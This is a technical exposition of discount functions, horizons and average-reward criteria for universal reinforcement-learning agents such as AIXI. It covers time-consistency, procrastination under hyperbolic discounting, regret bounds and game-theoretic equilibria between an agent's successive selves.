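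A horizon that grows with age avoids this. Under the quadratic discount, the horizon eventually exceeds any fixed waiting time, and nobody has to choose a time scale such as m or 1/(1−γ) beforehand. Hutter found the idea appealing because people aged k seem rarely to plan more than about k years ahead. Lattimore and Hutter observe that people generally become less short-sighted with age. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* recommends the quadratic discount, and Legg and Hutter also considered it more promising than a geometric one.

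Some arbitrariness remains, because the designer must still choose the exponent, which sets the ratio of horizon to age, and the starting value of the step counter. If the counter starts at 1,000 instead of 1, the quadratic agent looks 1,000 steps ahead from its first action, but a geometric agent's horizon is unchanged. A young agent's short horizon also makes it turn down slow investments that it may never be offered again. As for learning, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* cites horizon growth slower than age as a necessary condition for becoming optimal on average in the limit.

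Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discounts in a simulation. Their agent knew its environment and planned by sampling possible futures. It could take a reward of 4 at any step, or forgo it for six steps to earn 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent with γ of 0.4 or less always took the small reward and earned 792, while one with γ of 0.6 or more always pursued the large reward and earned 33,000. With a power discount of exponent 1.01, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two, and finally pursued only the large reward, earning 15,412 in total.

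Lamont and colleagues attribute this change to the growing horizon, but the stated weights do not support that explanation. With an exponent of 1.01, the half-tail horizon is about 10^30 times the agent's age. Even at step 1, the reward of 1,000 is worth, after discounting, more than ten times the small rewards the agent gives up for it. An exact planner would have pursued the large reward from the start, so the early short-sightedness must come from the approximate search or its implementation.

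### Hutter's universal discount

The argument against constant horizons also applies to growing ones. If the investment always takes twice the agent's current age to pay off, the quadratic agent never accepts it, while the near-harmonic agent accepts it from step 4 onwards. If the wait is 2^k steps at step k, the near-harmonic agent soon refuses as well. For every discount in the table, some waiting time grows too fast for the agent to keep investing.

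In 2003 Hutter proposed the discount γ_k = 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. It was meant to give a longer horizon than all of these. The weights add up to at most 1, for the same reason that the environment weights do. Hutter states that the resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function, and that a longer horizon is impossible if the reward sum must be finite and a program must be able to approximate that sum from below.

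The tail is long because, for any computable function f that never decreases, adding a fixed number of bits, c, to calculate f turns a program that prints i into one that prints i + f(i). Step i + f(i) therefore has at least 2^(−c) times the weight of step i. Summing over all steps i from k onwards shows that, at every age k, at least a share 2^(−c) of the remaining weight lies at or beyond step k + f(k). Under the quadratic discount, by contrast, the share beyond step k + k² is 1/(k+1), which goes to zero as k grows.

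The weights in the universal discount do not fall steadily. The number 2^100 has 31 digits but a very short description, so a reward at step 2^100 counts for far more than a reward at almost any other step whose number has 31 digits. For most k the weight is at most 1/k, and it is never less than a constant times 1/(k log² k). Hutter therefore compares the universal discount to a near-harmonic one.

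Hutter favoured the universal discount because an environment can make an agent with a long horizon behave like one with a short horizon by giving smaller rewards for later successes. The same method works with simpler discounts. To make a quadratic agent act like a geometric one with γ = 0.95, the environment multiplies the reward at step k by k(k+1) · 0.95^k. This factor never exceeds 212, so dividing by 212 keeps all rewards between 0 and 1. Making the geometric agent act like a quadratic one requires the inverse factor, which is about 550,000 at step 500 and keeps growing, so bounded rewards cannot do it. Any computable discount sequence, multiplied by a small enough constant, stays below the universal one at every step, so environments with bounded rewards can make a universally discounted agent act as if it used any of these sequences.

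The drawback is that no program can calculate 2^(−K(k)) exactly, so an agent that uses it cannot work out precisely how much even its next reward counts.

### Should a universal agent's farsightedness have a limit?

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), Hutter thought that a horizon proportional to the agent's age might serve every practical need, but he felt "uncomfortable" about building such a limit into the theory from the start. He said so again in 2003. AIXI is supposed to be free of assumptions about its task, and a limited horizon rules out some plans before the agent has learned anything.

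The same paper also gives a reason to limit the horizon. The proof that the mixture ξ predicts well covers only stretches much shorter than the history so far. A constant horizon meets this condition once the agent is old enough. An agent with quadratic discounting never meets it, because at step k it looks k steps ahead, and the near-harmonic and universal discounts make an agent look much further still. With these discounts, most of the weight in the agent's choice falls on predictions that the proof does not cover.

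Hutter suggested that this might do little harm. If errors about the distant future are effectively random, they may have less and less influence on which action looks best. He proved this for environments made up of independent episodes, but in those environments the agent gains nothing by looking beyond the current episode. The investment example is harder, because the better choice depends entirely on what happens after a long wait.

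Knowing more about the environment would not settle how long the agent should wait. Two agents that both know they must wait 50 steps will still choose differently if one uses γ = 0.95 and the other is at step 100 of a quadratic discount. Neither is mistaken, because each maximises the sum defined by its own weights. Genewein and colleagues likewise consider no discounting scheme uniquely right. Even the universal discount requires choosing a universal computer, because K depends on that choice.

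## Why not use an infinite horizon without discounting, or average reward?

Fixed lifetimes and discount sequences both require a designer to decide how much the distant future counts. A designer could try to avoid this decision by planning for a finite lifetime and letting it grow without limit, or by maximising the average reward per step over an endless future. Both methods work in many simple environments. In the general environments that AIXI faces, however, the growing lifetime can produce an agent that never collects any reward, and average reward gives the agent no reason to behave well at any particular step.

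### The work-and-holiday example

Hutter describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after every √l consecutive days of work. Each day of work gives a reward of 0 and each day of holiday a reward of 1. Ten days of work therefore earn 100 days of holiday, and 11 days earn 121.

The holiday grows with the square of the number of days worked, so the agent does best to work in one long stretch. If its lifetime is m days, it should work for s days and rest for s² days, where s + s² = m. With m = 110, it works for 10 days and rests for 100. An agent that alternates 2 days of work with 4 days of rest gets only 72 days of holiday in the same time.

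| Lifetime m | Days of work | Days of holiday | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.667 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.990 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| limit as m → ∞ | every day | none | 0 |

The best plan gets better as the lifetime grows, but the holiday also starts later. In the limit, the holiday never starts, so the agent works forever and gets no reward, which is the worst possible result. The delay example has the same flaw, but there the agent misses only one reward.

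Hutter points out that an agent that knows the rule fails in the same way, so ignorance of the rule is not the cause. AIXI would probably discover the rule after trying both actions for a while, and then it too would work forever.

Discounting prevents this. With γ = 0.95, the best plan is to work for 5 days, rest for 25 and repeat. With γ = 0.999, it is to work for 35 days and rest for 1,225.

### Choosing an action for an infinite horizon

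In some environments the best action keeps changing as m grows, so it has no limit. Hutter's construction still selects an action. For the current step, it collects the best actions for all lifetimes of at least m in a set. Raising m removes some lifetimes, so the set can shrink, but it never becomes empty. Because there are finitely many actions, the set eventually stops shrinking, and the actions left are those that are best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. If one action is best for every odd lifetime and another for every even one, both remain, and the agent can pick whichever comes first in some fixed order.

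This gives a version of AIXI that needs no chosen horizon and does not require the total reward to converge. But in the holiday example it selects work every day. On day 1, work is the start of the best plan for a lifetime of 110 days. After ten days of work, an eleventh makes sense only if the lifetime is longer than 110 days. After a hundred days of work, another makes sense only if the lifetime is longer than 10,100 days. Each day of work is right for some lifetimes, but no single lifetime justifies working every day. The construction does not take into account the total reward of the resulting policy.

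A good policy for an endless life does exist. The agent can work for 1 day and rest for 1, work for 2 and rest for 4, work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. Its average reward is 0.875 after ten rounds and 0.985 after a hundred, and tends to 1.

Hutter conjectured that the infinite horizon leads to correct behaviour in "weakly separable" environments, a loose term for those that meet certain broad conditions. One condition is that the environment is *farsighted*, meaning that the best action settles down as m grows. Another is that it is *asymptotically learnable*, meaning that the share of steps on which AIXI acts differently from an agent that knows the environment goes to zero. The holiday example is farsighted, because the best action settles on work. It is also asymptotically learnable if AIXI behaves as Hutter expects, since both agents then work forever. Because the example's rewards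 depend on actions from long before, Hutter suspected that it violates some condition of this kind, but he did not identify which. The conjecture therefore needs a more precise condition before anyone can prove it.

In 1962, David Blackwell proved that if an environment has finitely many states and actions, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, then some policy is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1 (described in Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*). The designer then only needs a large enough γ, though it is hard to find out how large. The holiday example has no such policy, because the best stretch of work keeps getting longer as γ approaches 1. Blackwell's result doesn't cover this example because the environment has to keep track of how long the agent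 has worked, which takes infinitely many states.

### What long-run average reward ignores

The long-run average reward is the limit of (r_1 + … + r_m)/m as m grows. If rewards are bounded, this average stays within the same bounds, so it needs no discount. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses the average reward for agents that never stop learning because it emphasises long-term performance.

The weakness of average reward is that no finite stretch of rewards affects it. If an agent earns 0 for the first million steps and 1 at every step thereafter, its average at step m is 1 − 1,000,000/m, which tends to 1. An agent that earns 1 from the start has the same long-run average. Even infinitely many bad steps can leave the long-run average unchanged. An agent that earns 0 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 1 at all others, has missed only 100 rewards after 10,000 steps, and its average also tends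 to 1.

This makes the criterion a poor guide to choosing individual actions. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can still achieve a long-run average of 1, so taking the worse action once more doesn't lower the average it can achieve. This is true at every step, yet an agent that takes the worse action every time has an average of 0.

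Bad actions, unlike bad rewards, can do lasting damage. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call an environment *recoverable* if, after any finite series of actions, the agent can still reach the best long-run average, in the sense of coming close to it again and again. In one of their examples, an agent that has moved n steps away from the only rewarding position needs n steps to get back. One such excursion has no effect on the long-run average, but if the agent keeps making excursions, each as long as its life up to that point, it loses a fixed share of its reward. For agents that have to learn, the paper therefore adds a stricter condition on the speed of recovery, *value-stability*, which requires the loss from k bad steps to become negligible compared with k.

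When rewards depend on chance, an agent that maximises its expected average reward may never receive that average in its single lifetime. Suppose a coin toss at the first step decides whether the agent earns 1 forever or 0 forever. The expected average is 1/2, but the agent's actual average will be either 0 or 1. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) calls such reward processes non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many runs can differ from the average over time in a single run.

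### Breaking ties with differential gain

A finer criterion can separate policies that have the same long-run average g. The *differential gain* adds up the amounts by which the rewards exceed or fall short of g:

(r_1 − g) + (r_2 − g) + (r_3 − g) + …

The agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step afterwards has a differential gain of −1,000,000. The agent that earns 1 per step from the start has a differential gain of 0, so it ranks higher.

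Dewanto and Gallagher discuss a closely related quantity, the *bias*, and its connection to discounting. If the first reward has weight 1, the next γ, and so on, a policy's expected discounted total in a finite-state environment is

g/(1−γ) + bias + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

For example, suppose a policy earns 0 for ten steps and then 1 per step. Its average is 1 and its bias is −10. With γ = 0.999, the formula without the error term gives 1,000 − 10 = 990, and the exact total is about 990.04. As γ approaches 1, the first term dominates, so the policy with the higher average has the higher discounted total. If two policies have the same average, the one with the higher bias has the higher total.

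Sometimes policies tie on bias as well. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example with three states in which two policies each earn a total of 2 before the rewards stop. Both policies have the same average reward and the same bias, and only a third criterion separates them. With more states, separating policies may take more criteria. AIXI's environments can have infinitely many states, so there may be no last criterion that settles every comparison.

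Hutter does not object to an infinite differential gain, because one can still rank plus or minus infinity against finite numbers. The greater difficulty is that the sum may have no limit, finite or infinite. Suppose an agent receives one reward of 1, then two of 0, three of 1, four of 0, and so on. The average reward tends to 1/2, but the differential sum at the ends of the runs is 0.5, −0.5, 1, −1, 1.5, −1.5 and so on, with swings that grow without bound.

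### When do average and discounted value agree?

The average may also fail to converge. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* compares the average past reward from step 1 to step m, as m grows, with the discounted future value from step k onwards, as k grows. Its main theorem is that, for every sequence of bounded rewards and every summable discount sequence whose weights never increase, the two limits are equal if both exist.

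The last condition is necessary. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount gives no weight to the steps with reward 1, the discounted value is always 0, but the average reward tends to 1/2.

Two further theorems use the quasi-horizon, Γ_k/γ_k, to give conditions under which one limit guarantees the other. If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to k, convergence of the average implies that the discounted value converges to the same number. If it grows at most in proportion to k, convergence of the discounted value implies that the average converges to the same number. Neither condition can be weakened, because for every non-increasing discount that violates one of them, some reward sequence has the limit that the corresponding theorem assumes but not the other limit.

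The quasi-horizon of a geometric discount is constant, so only the second theorem applies to it. The quasi-horizon of the near-harmonic discount grows faster than k, so only the first theorem applies. Quadratic and other power discounts satisfy the conditions of both theorems, so each limit exists exactly when the other does.

The proof of the first theorem rewrites the discounted value as a combination of averages. Each weight γ_i is the sum of all later decreases γ_j − γ_{j+1}, for j from i onwards, and none of these is negative. Grouping the rewards by these decreases gives

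V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_{j≥k} (γ_j − γ_{j+1}) · [j·U_j − (k−1)·U_{k−1}]

where U_j is the average reward up to step j. The bracket is the total reward from step k to step j. Suppose that from some point on, every average lies within ε of a number α. Then V_k lies within (1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k)·ε of α. Under the quadratic discount, kγ_k/Γ_k is less than 1, so the error is at most 3ε. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, kγ_k/Γ_k is k/20, so the bound grows with age and eventually guarantees nothing.

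Two reward sequences show the difference. The first is the one above, with runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. In the second, the runs double in length, with one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0 and so on.

| Length of runs | Average so far | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | tends to 1/2 | swings between 0 and 1 | tends to 1/2 | tends to 1/2 |
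| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between 0 and 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | tends to 1/2 |

In the first sequence, the runs near step 20,000 are about 200 steps long. At the start of a run, a geometric agent with a half-tail horizon of 14 steps gives almost no weight to rewards beyond that run, so its value is close to 1 if the run is ones and close to 0 if it is zeros. The quadratic agent's horizon covers about 80 runs, so the ones and zeros nearly balance in its value.

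In the second sequence, each run is about as long as everything before it. The agent has received 21 ones after 31 steps and still 21 after 63, so the average falls from about 2/3 to 1/3. At the start of a run of ones, the quadratic discount puts half of the remaining weight on that run, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after that, and so on. Only the runs of ones contribute, so the value is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. At the start of a run of zeros, it is 1/3. Under the near-harmonic discount, the run that begins at step 2^j holds only about 1/(j+1) of the remaining weight. Here the value converges, but very slowly, because even the run that begins at step 2^100 holds about 1% of the remaining weight.

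Ryabko and Hutter note that the equality also holds for probabilistic environments, in expectation over the history.

### Maximising the average and maximising discounted reward

These theorems compare two ways of scoring the same rewards. They do not imply that an agent can achieve the same score under both criteria when it chooses its policy separately for each.

A related classical theorem by Hardy and Littlewood keeps the starting point fixed and lets γ approach 1 instead. For a given reward sequence, the discounted value converges if and only if the average does, and to the same limit. Renault (2013), in *General limit value in Dynamic Programming*, reports that this can fail when the rewards depend on an agent's decisions. In 1992, Lehrer and Sorin found a problem in which the best attainable average and the best attainable discounted value have different limits.

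A stricter holiday rule has the same effect. Suppose the agent may take only one holiday, which can last no longer than the work before it. With a known lifetime of m days, the agent works for the first half and rests for the second, earning an average reward of 1/2. With a discount factor γ, working for n days and then resting for n has value γ^n − γ^(2n), which peaks at about 1/4 when γ^n is about 1/2. As the agent becomes more patient, the best average reward stays at 1/2 and the best discounted value stays at about 1/4.

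With finitely many states, such a gap cannot arise. Renault considers any weights that add up to 1 and measures *impatience* as the sum of the absolute differences between successive weights. Impatience is 1/m for a fixed lifetime of m steps and 1 − γ for a geometric discount. In a finite-state problem, the best attainable values converge to the same limit for every sequence of weightings whose impatience goes to zero. The quadratic discount's weights from step k onward, rescaled to add up to 1, have an impatience of 1/(k+1), which goes to zero as the agent ages.

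Renault (2008), in *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming*, further distinguishes limit value from uniform value, which matters for an agent that does not know how long it will live. A problem has a *limit value* if the best average reward for a known lifetime converges as the lifetime grows. It also has a *uniform value* if, for any margin, however small, a single plan comes within that margin of the limit for every sufficiently long lifetime. Hutter's original example has a uniform value of 1, achieved by the plan with ever longer rounds of work and rest. The version with a single holiday has a limit value of 1/2 but no uniform value, because every plan either never rests or uses up its holiday and earns nothing afterwards. Every plan therefore has a long-run average of 0, so an agent that maximises this average has no reason to prefer a thousand years of holiday to none.

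## Which discounting schemes keep an agent to its plan?

At each step, an agent makes a new plan and takes the first action in it. If the weights it gives to future rewards have changed since the last step, it may drop the old plan even though it has learned nothing new. Some discounting schemes don't cause this in any environment, while others can make an agent put off a reward forever.

### A weight vector for every age

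The economist Paul Samuelson's model of 1937, still the standard one, weights a future reward by its delay, the number of steps between now and then. Lattimore and Hutter allow the weights to change with the agent's age as well. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. At step k it then maximises the expected value of

d_k(k) · r_k + d_k(k+1) · r_{k+1} + d_k(k+2) · r_{k+2} + …

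These lists of weights, one for each age k, form the columns of a *discount matrix*. The matrix is *time-consistent* if, in every environment, any policy that is optimal under the weights of one age is also optimal over the remaining steps under the weights of every other age.

Hyperbolic discounting, with d_k(t) = 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), is not time-consistent. Suppose a step is a week, κ is 1, and the agent must choose between $20 and $50 three weeks later. If the $20 is available now, it is worth 20 and the $50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5. If the $20 is three years (156 weeks) away, it is worth 20/157, or about 0.13, and the $50 is worth 50/160, or about 0.31. The agent therefore plans to wait for the $50, but takes the $20 when the time comes. Lattimore and Hutter note that many people state these preferences, and that hyperbolic weights can explain them. Under geometric discounting, three extra weeks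 always multiply the weight by γ³, so the preference never reverses.

### When does the old plan survive?

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount matrix is time-consistent exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α_k with

d_k(t) = α_k · d_1(t) for all t ≥ k

The discount weights may change with the agent's age only by a common positive factor. This is sufficient to keep the agent to its plan, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

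To show that the condition is necessary, suppose the agent at step 1 gives some later step t₂ half as much weight as an earlier step t₁, but at step k gives it 0.8 times as much. At step k, the environment offers a choice between a reward of 0.65 at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. With its step 1 weights, the agent values the later reward the same as a reward of 0.5 at t₁, so it plans to take the 0.65. With its step k weights, it values the later reward the same as 0.8 at t₁, so it waits. The same construction works for any two different ratios, with the reward at t₁ set halfway between them. (If that reward is above 1, dividing both rewards by it brings them back into the allowed interval.) If the agent gives a step no weight at one age and some weight at another, a choice between a reward at that step and nothing separates the two ages, because the agent is indifferent at only one of them.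 A consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio between the weights of every pair of future steps, so its weights can change only by a common factor.

The theorem leads quickly to an older result. Suppose the weights depend only on delay, so that the agent at step 2 treats step t + 1 as the agent at step 1 treats step t. Then d_2(t+1) = d_1(t). Consistency also requires d_2(t+1) = α_2 · d_1(t+1). Together these give

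d_1(t+1) = d_1(t) / α_2

Each weight is a constant fraction of the previous one, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α_2. Equal weights on all steps are the limiting case γ = 1. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the continuous-time version for a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. In his example, someone who in 1956 divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that division in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

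Geometric discounting, also called exponential discounting, is the only consistent form when weights depend only on delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes it as the only consistent form, but weights that depend on calendar date can also be consistent. Strotz separated delay from date with the example of a person who looks forward to champagne on September 26, either because it is soon or because it is their birthday. The birthday counts for the same amount however near it is, so it gives no reason to change plans.

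A quadratic discount tied to absolute time gives step t the weight 1/(t(t+1)) at every age, so α_k = 1. If the agent divides its value by the tail weight, as universal agents usually do, then α_k = Γ_1/Γ_k, which scales every weight at age k equally. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that this kind of discounting is time-consistent for any discount sequence. AIXI with a discount sequence therefore never changes its plan merely because time has passed. Conversely, every time-consistent discount matrix is a single discount sequence, apart from scaling.

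The same quadratic weights no longer keep an agent to its plan if they depend on delay rather than absolute time. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 0.5 at step 101 or 1 at step 111. At step 1, both weightings give step 111 about 83% of the weight of step 101, so the agent plans to wait under either one. At step 101, the ratio is still 83% if the weights depend on absolute time, and the agent waits. If they depend on delay, the ratio has fallen to 2/(11 · 12), or about 1.5%, and the agent takes the 0.5.

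An agent can become more farsighted with age and still keep to its plan if the discount factor it uses for each step is the same whenever it plans. Under the quadratic discount, the weight is multiplied by t/(t+2) from step t to step t + 1, a factor of 0.83 at step 10 and 0.98 at step 100. The agent already uses 0.98 for step 100 when it plans at step 1, so reaching that step doesn't change its plan. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.95 and switches to 0.98 at step 100 may change its plan, because its earlier plans used 0.95 throughout. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that an agent cannot consistently adapt γ as it ages.

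| Scheme | Weight at age k on the reward at step t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | yes |
| Geometric | γ^t, or γ^(t−k) | yes |
| Quadratic in absolute time | 1/(t(t+1)) | yes |
| Quadratic in delay | 1/((t−k+1)(t−k+2)) | no |
| Moving horizon H | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | no |
| Hyperbolic in delay | 1/(1+κ(t−k)) | no |
| Geometric with γ changing with age | γ_k^(t−k) | no |

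Hyperbolic discounting also becomes consistent if the agent measures delay from the start of the task. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use this approach for tasks of known length. The agent then needs a policy that depends on time as well as state, because the effect of a delay changes during the task. With κ = 1, one step of delay halves the weight at the start, but nine steps later it multiplies the weight by 10/11. Moghimi et al. criticise an earlier deep-learning method by Fedus et al. for enforcing one policy for all times, and report better performance on Atari games with the time-dependent version.

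### Postponing forever

In Lattimore and Hutter's delay example, an agent can collect a single payout, worth t/(t+1) if collected at step t. They consider an agent with a moving horizon of H = 2, which weighs the current step and the next one equally. At step 1 it can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, intending to collect at step 2. At step 2 it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, and the agent earns nothing.

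A longer moving horizon does not help. With H = 1,000, the best plan is always to collect 999 steps from now, so the agent never collects. With a fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps, the last step does not move, so the agent reaches it and collects a reward of 1,000/1,001.

A cut-off that grows with the agent's age also fails. Hutter considered giving equal weight to the next βk steps at age k. With β = 2, the agent in this environment always sees a later step with a better payout, so it waits forever. Hutter thought this scheme would behave much like a power discount. But under any power discount k^(−1−ε), the discounted payout for collecting at step t is t^(−ε)/(t+1), which falls as t grows, so the agent collects 1/2 at step 1. It gives up some reward here, but a power discount cannot make it postpone forever.

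Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth, so they use a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because most strategic games do not reward delay in this way.

### The AIXIjs experiments

Lamont and colleagues also looked for changes of plan in their 2017 simulation, where the agent chooses between an immediate reward of 4 and a delayed reward of 1,000. They ran it in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator for universal agents. At each step they read the agent's plan from its search tree, and they counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one planned a step earlier. The search looked 10 steps ahead with 10,000 sampled futures for geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 7 steps ahead with 100,000 for power discounting.

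They found no inconsistent actions with geometric discounting, for γ from 0.1 to 1, or with power discounting at exponent 1.01. For hyperbolic discounting they varied κ from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. The agent went for the large reward when κ was below 1.8 and took the small one from 1.8 upwards, according to the extended abstract by Lamont and colleagues. (The full paper has the direction reversed, which does not fit the formula, since a larger κ makes an agent more short-sighted.)

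At κ = 1.8 the agent procrastinated. At every step it made the same plan, to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one. All 200 of its actions counted as inconsistent. At the other values of κ it did not change its plan, which does not contradict the theorem, because an inconsistent scheme must fail in some environment but need not fail in every one.

The stated weights do not explain the procrastination, however. At κ = 1.8, the large reward is worth 1,000/10 = 100 if the agent sets out at once, and 1,000/11.8, or about 85, if it sets out one step later. Postponing loses about 15 and gains only 4, so an exact planner would leave immediately. With a ten-step search, an exact planner would postpone only if κ were above about 8, far outside the tested range. As with the early short-sightedness under power discounting, the cause must lie in the approximate search or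 its implementation. The experiment shows what procrastination looks like in a planning agent, but it is weak evidence about hyperbolic discounting.

### How much do small inconsistencies cost?

A real program stores its weights with rounding errors and can search only so far ahead, so even a consistent scheme becomes slightly inconsistent in practice. Lattimore and Hutter limit the damage with a bound on *regret*, the amount that the agent at step 1 loses, by its own weights, because it will re-plan at every later step. They measure the difference between the weights at ages k and k + 1 by

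Δ_k = Σ_{t≥k+1} |d_k(t) − d_{k+1}(t)|

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{n−1}

where n is the first step from which no policy can expect more than ε in further reward, by the weights of step 1.

To see why, let π_k be the policy of re-planning at every step up to step k and then keeping to the plan made at step k. The original plan is π_1. By the weights of step 2, π_2 is at least as good as π_1. Replacing the weights of step 1 by those of step 2 changes the comparison between π_1 and π_n by at most Δ_1, because the two policies act alike at step 1 and their expected rewards at any later step differ by at most 1. The lead of π_1 over π_n, by the weights of step 1, is therefore at most Δ_1 plus the lead of π_2 over π_n by the weights of step 2. Repeating the argument adds Δ_2, Δ_3 and so on, until π_n meets itself and the lead is zero. Re-planning after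 step n can cost at most another ε. (The published proof compares each π_k with the policy that re-plans forever. This leaves a remainder in the weights of step n, which ε does not cover, but using π_n instead closes the gap.)

Rescaling the weights changes the bound but not the agent's choices. Writing geometric weights as γ^(t−k) makes every Δ_k equal to 1 and the bound useless, even though the agent never changes its plan. Writing the same weights as γ^t makes every Δ_k equal to 0. The weights should therefore be put on a common scale before applying the bound.

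Rounding errors in the discount weights cause little regret. With γ = 0.95 and a relative error of at most one in ten million in each weight, the regret is at most about 0.00007, compared with a total weight of 19.

For a search that stops after N steps, each step the agent takes brings one new reward within the search depth, so Δ_k is the weight of step k + N. The agent's regret relative to its own truncated plan at step 1 is then at most the total weight of steps N + 1 to 2N. Relative to the best plan of unlimited depth, it can lose at most a further Γ_{N+1}, the total weight of all steps beyond the first search.

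For γ = 0.95 and N = 100, these losses add up to at most 1.2% of the highest possible discounted reward. The same limit holds at every later step. With a quadratic discount and N = 100, the limit is 1.5% at step 1 but almost 100% at step 10,000, where the next 100 steps hold only 1% of the remaining weight. An agent whose horizon grows therefore needs to search further ahead as it ages.

The bound cannot be improved much in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that, at each step before some step n, ignores the current reward and gives equal weight to all later rewards before step n. The agent can start a steady stream of rewards at any time, and the stream is slightly better if it starts a step later, so the agent keeps delaying. Measured with its step-1 weights, it loses almost n − 2, and the bound is slightly above n − 2.

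### A game between successive selves

An agent that knows its weights will change can plan for the change. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and described two strategies. Under *precommitment*, a person removes future options or attaches a penalty to them, for example by joining a savings club that pays poor interest. Under *consistent planning*, a person chooses the best of the plans that they will actually carry out.

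Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses a single action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by the weights of its own step. In their example, the agent at step 1 gives the first three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it gives the remaining two steps weights of 3 and 1. The agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1, or accept 1 and choose again at step 2.

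| Course of action | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | no choice left |
| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then accept 1 and wait for 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that expects to keep to its plan continues at step 1, expecting a value of 9. At step 2 it prefers the immediate 3, so it ends up with a value of 5 by the weights of step 1. An agent that foresees this takes the 4, for a value of 8. If it could commit to the plan at step 1, it would get 9.

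Making one option worse can help such an agent. Suppose the immediate reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. At step 2, taking it is then worth 3 and waiting is worth 6, so the agent waits. It can therefore safely continue at step 1 and get 9.

Lattimore and Hutter use the same change to prove that no discount sequence can reproduce this behaviour in general. Chance decides which of two versions of the game the agent faces. The agent prefers the 4 to the rewards 1, 1, 3 in one version and does the opposite in the other. But an agent that maximises a single discounted sum must rank the two sequences the same way in both versions.

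A plan is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if, after every possible history, the player whose turn it is cannot gain by changing its own action while the others keep to the plan. In a game with a last step, working backwards from the end finds such a plan, as in the example. AIXI's interaction has no last step, so Lattimore and Hutter set all rewards after step n to zero, find an equilibrium for each n, and let n grow. Because the space of policies is compact, a subsequence of these equilibria converges. Distant rewards have a vanishing effect on value, so the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. The proof needs the same conditions as the existence of an optimal policy, and they must hold for the weights used at every age.

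An equilibrium always exists under these conditions, but there may be several. The delay example with H = 2 has exactly two deterministic ones. In the first, the agent collects at any odd step and waits at any even step. At an odd step, it knows it would not collect at the next step, so it collects now. At an even step, it knows it will collect a slightly larger reward at the next step, so it waits. The second equilibrium swaps odd and even. The agent earns 1/2 at step 1 under the first and 2/3 at step 2 under the second, and both are better than postponing forever.

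Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1 should choose the equilibrium worth 2/3, since it moves first. But it controls only its own action at step 1. If it waits and the agent at step 2 follows the other equilibrium, neither collects a reward until step 3, which is beyond the horizon of step 1. The players therefore have to agree on an equilibrium, and the definition does not specify how. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

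There is also a randomised equilibrium, in which the agent collects at each step t with probability 1 − 1/t². This gives collecting now and waiting the same value at every step, so no player can gain by deviating. Cao and Wang (2026) report in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that some problems with finitely many states have no equilibrium without randomisation. Lattimore and Hutter's deterministic equilibria can exist in more cases because their policies may use the whole history, including the step number. In the delay example, a deterministic agent that ignored the step number could not alternate between odd and even steps. It would have to always collect or always wait, and neither is an equilibrium.

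Cao and Wang prove that randomised equilibria exist even with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, provided the rewards don't grow too fast. They also add a small bonus for random behaviour to the problem. With this bonus and strong enough discounting, there is a unique equilibrium, and an algorithm that repeatedly updates the policy converges to it. They give a two-state example with weak discounting in which the algorithm alternates between two policies forever.

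## How computable is optimal behaviour under each horizon and discount?

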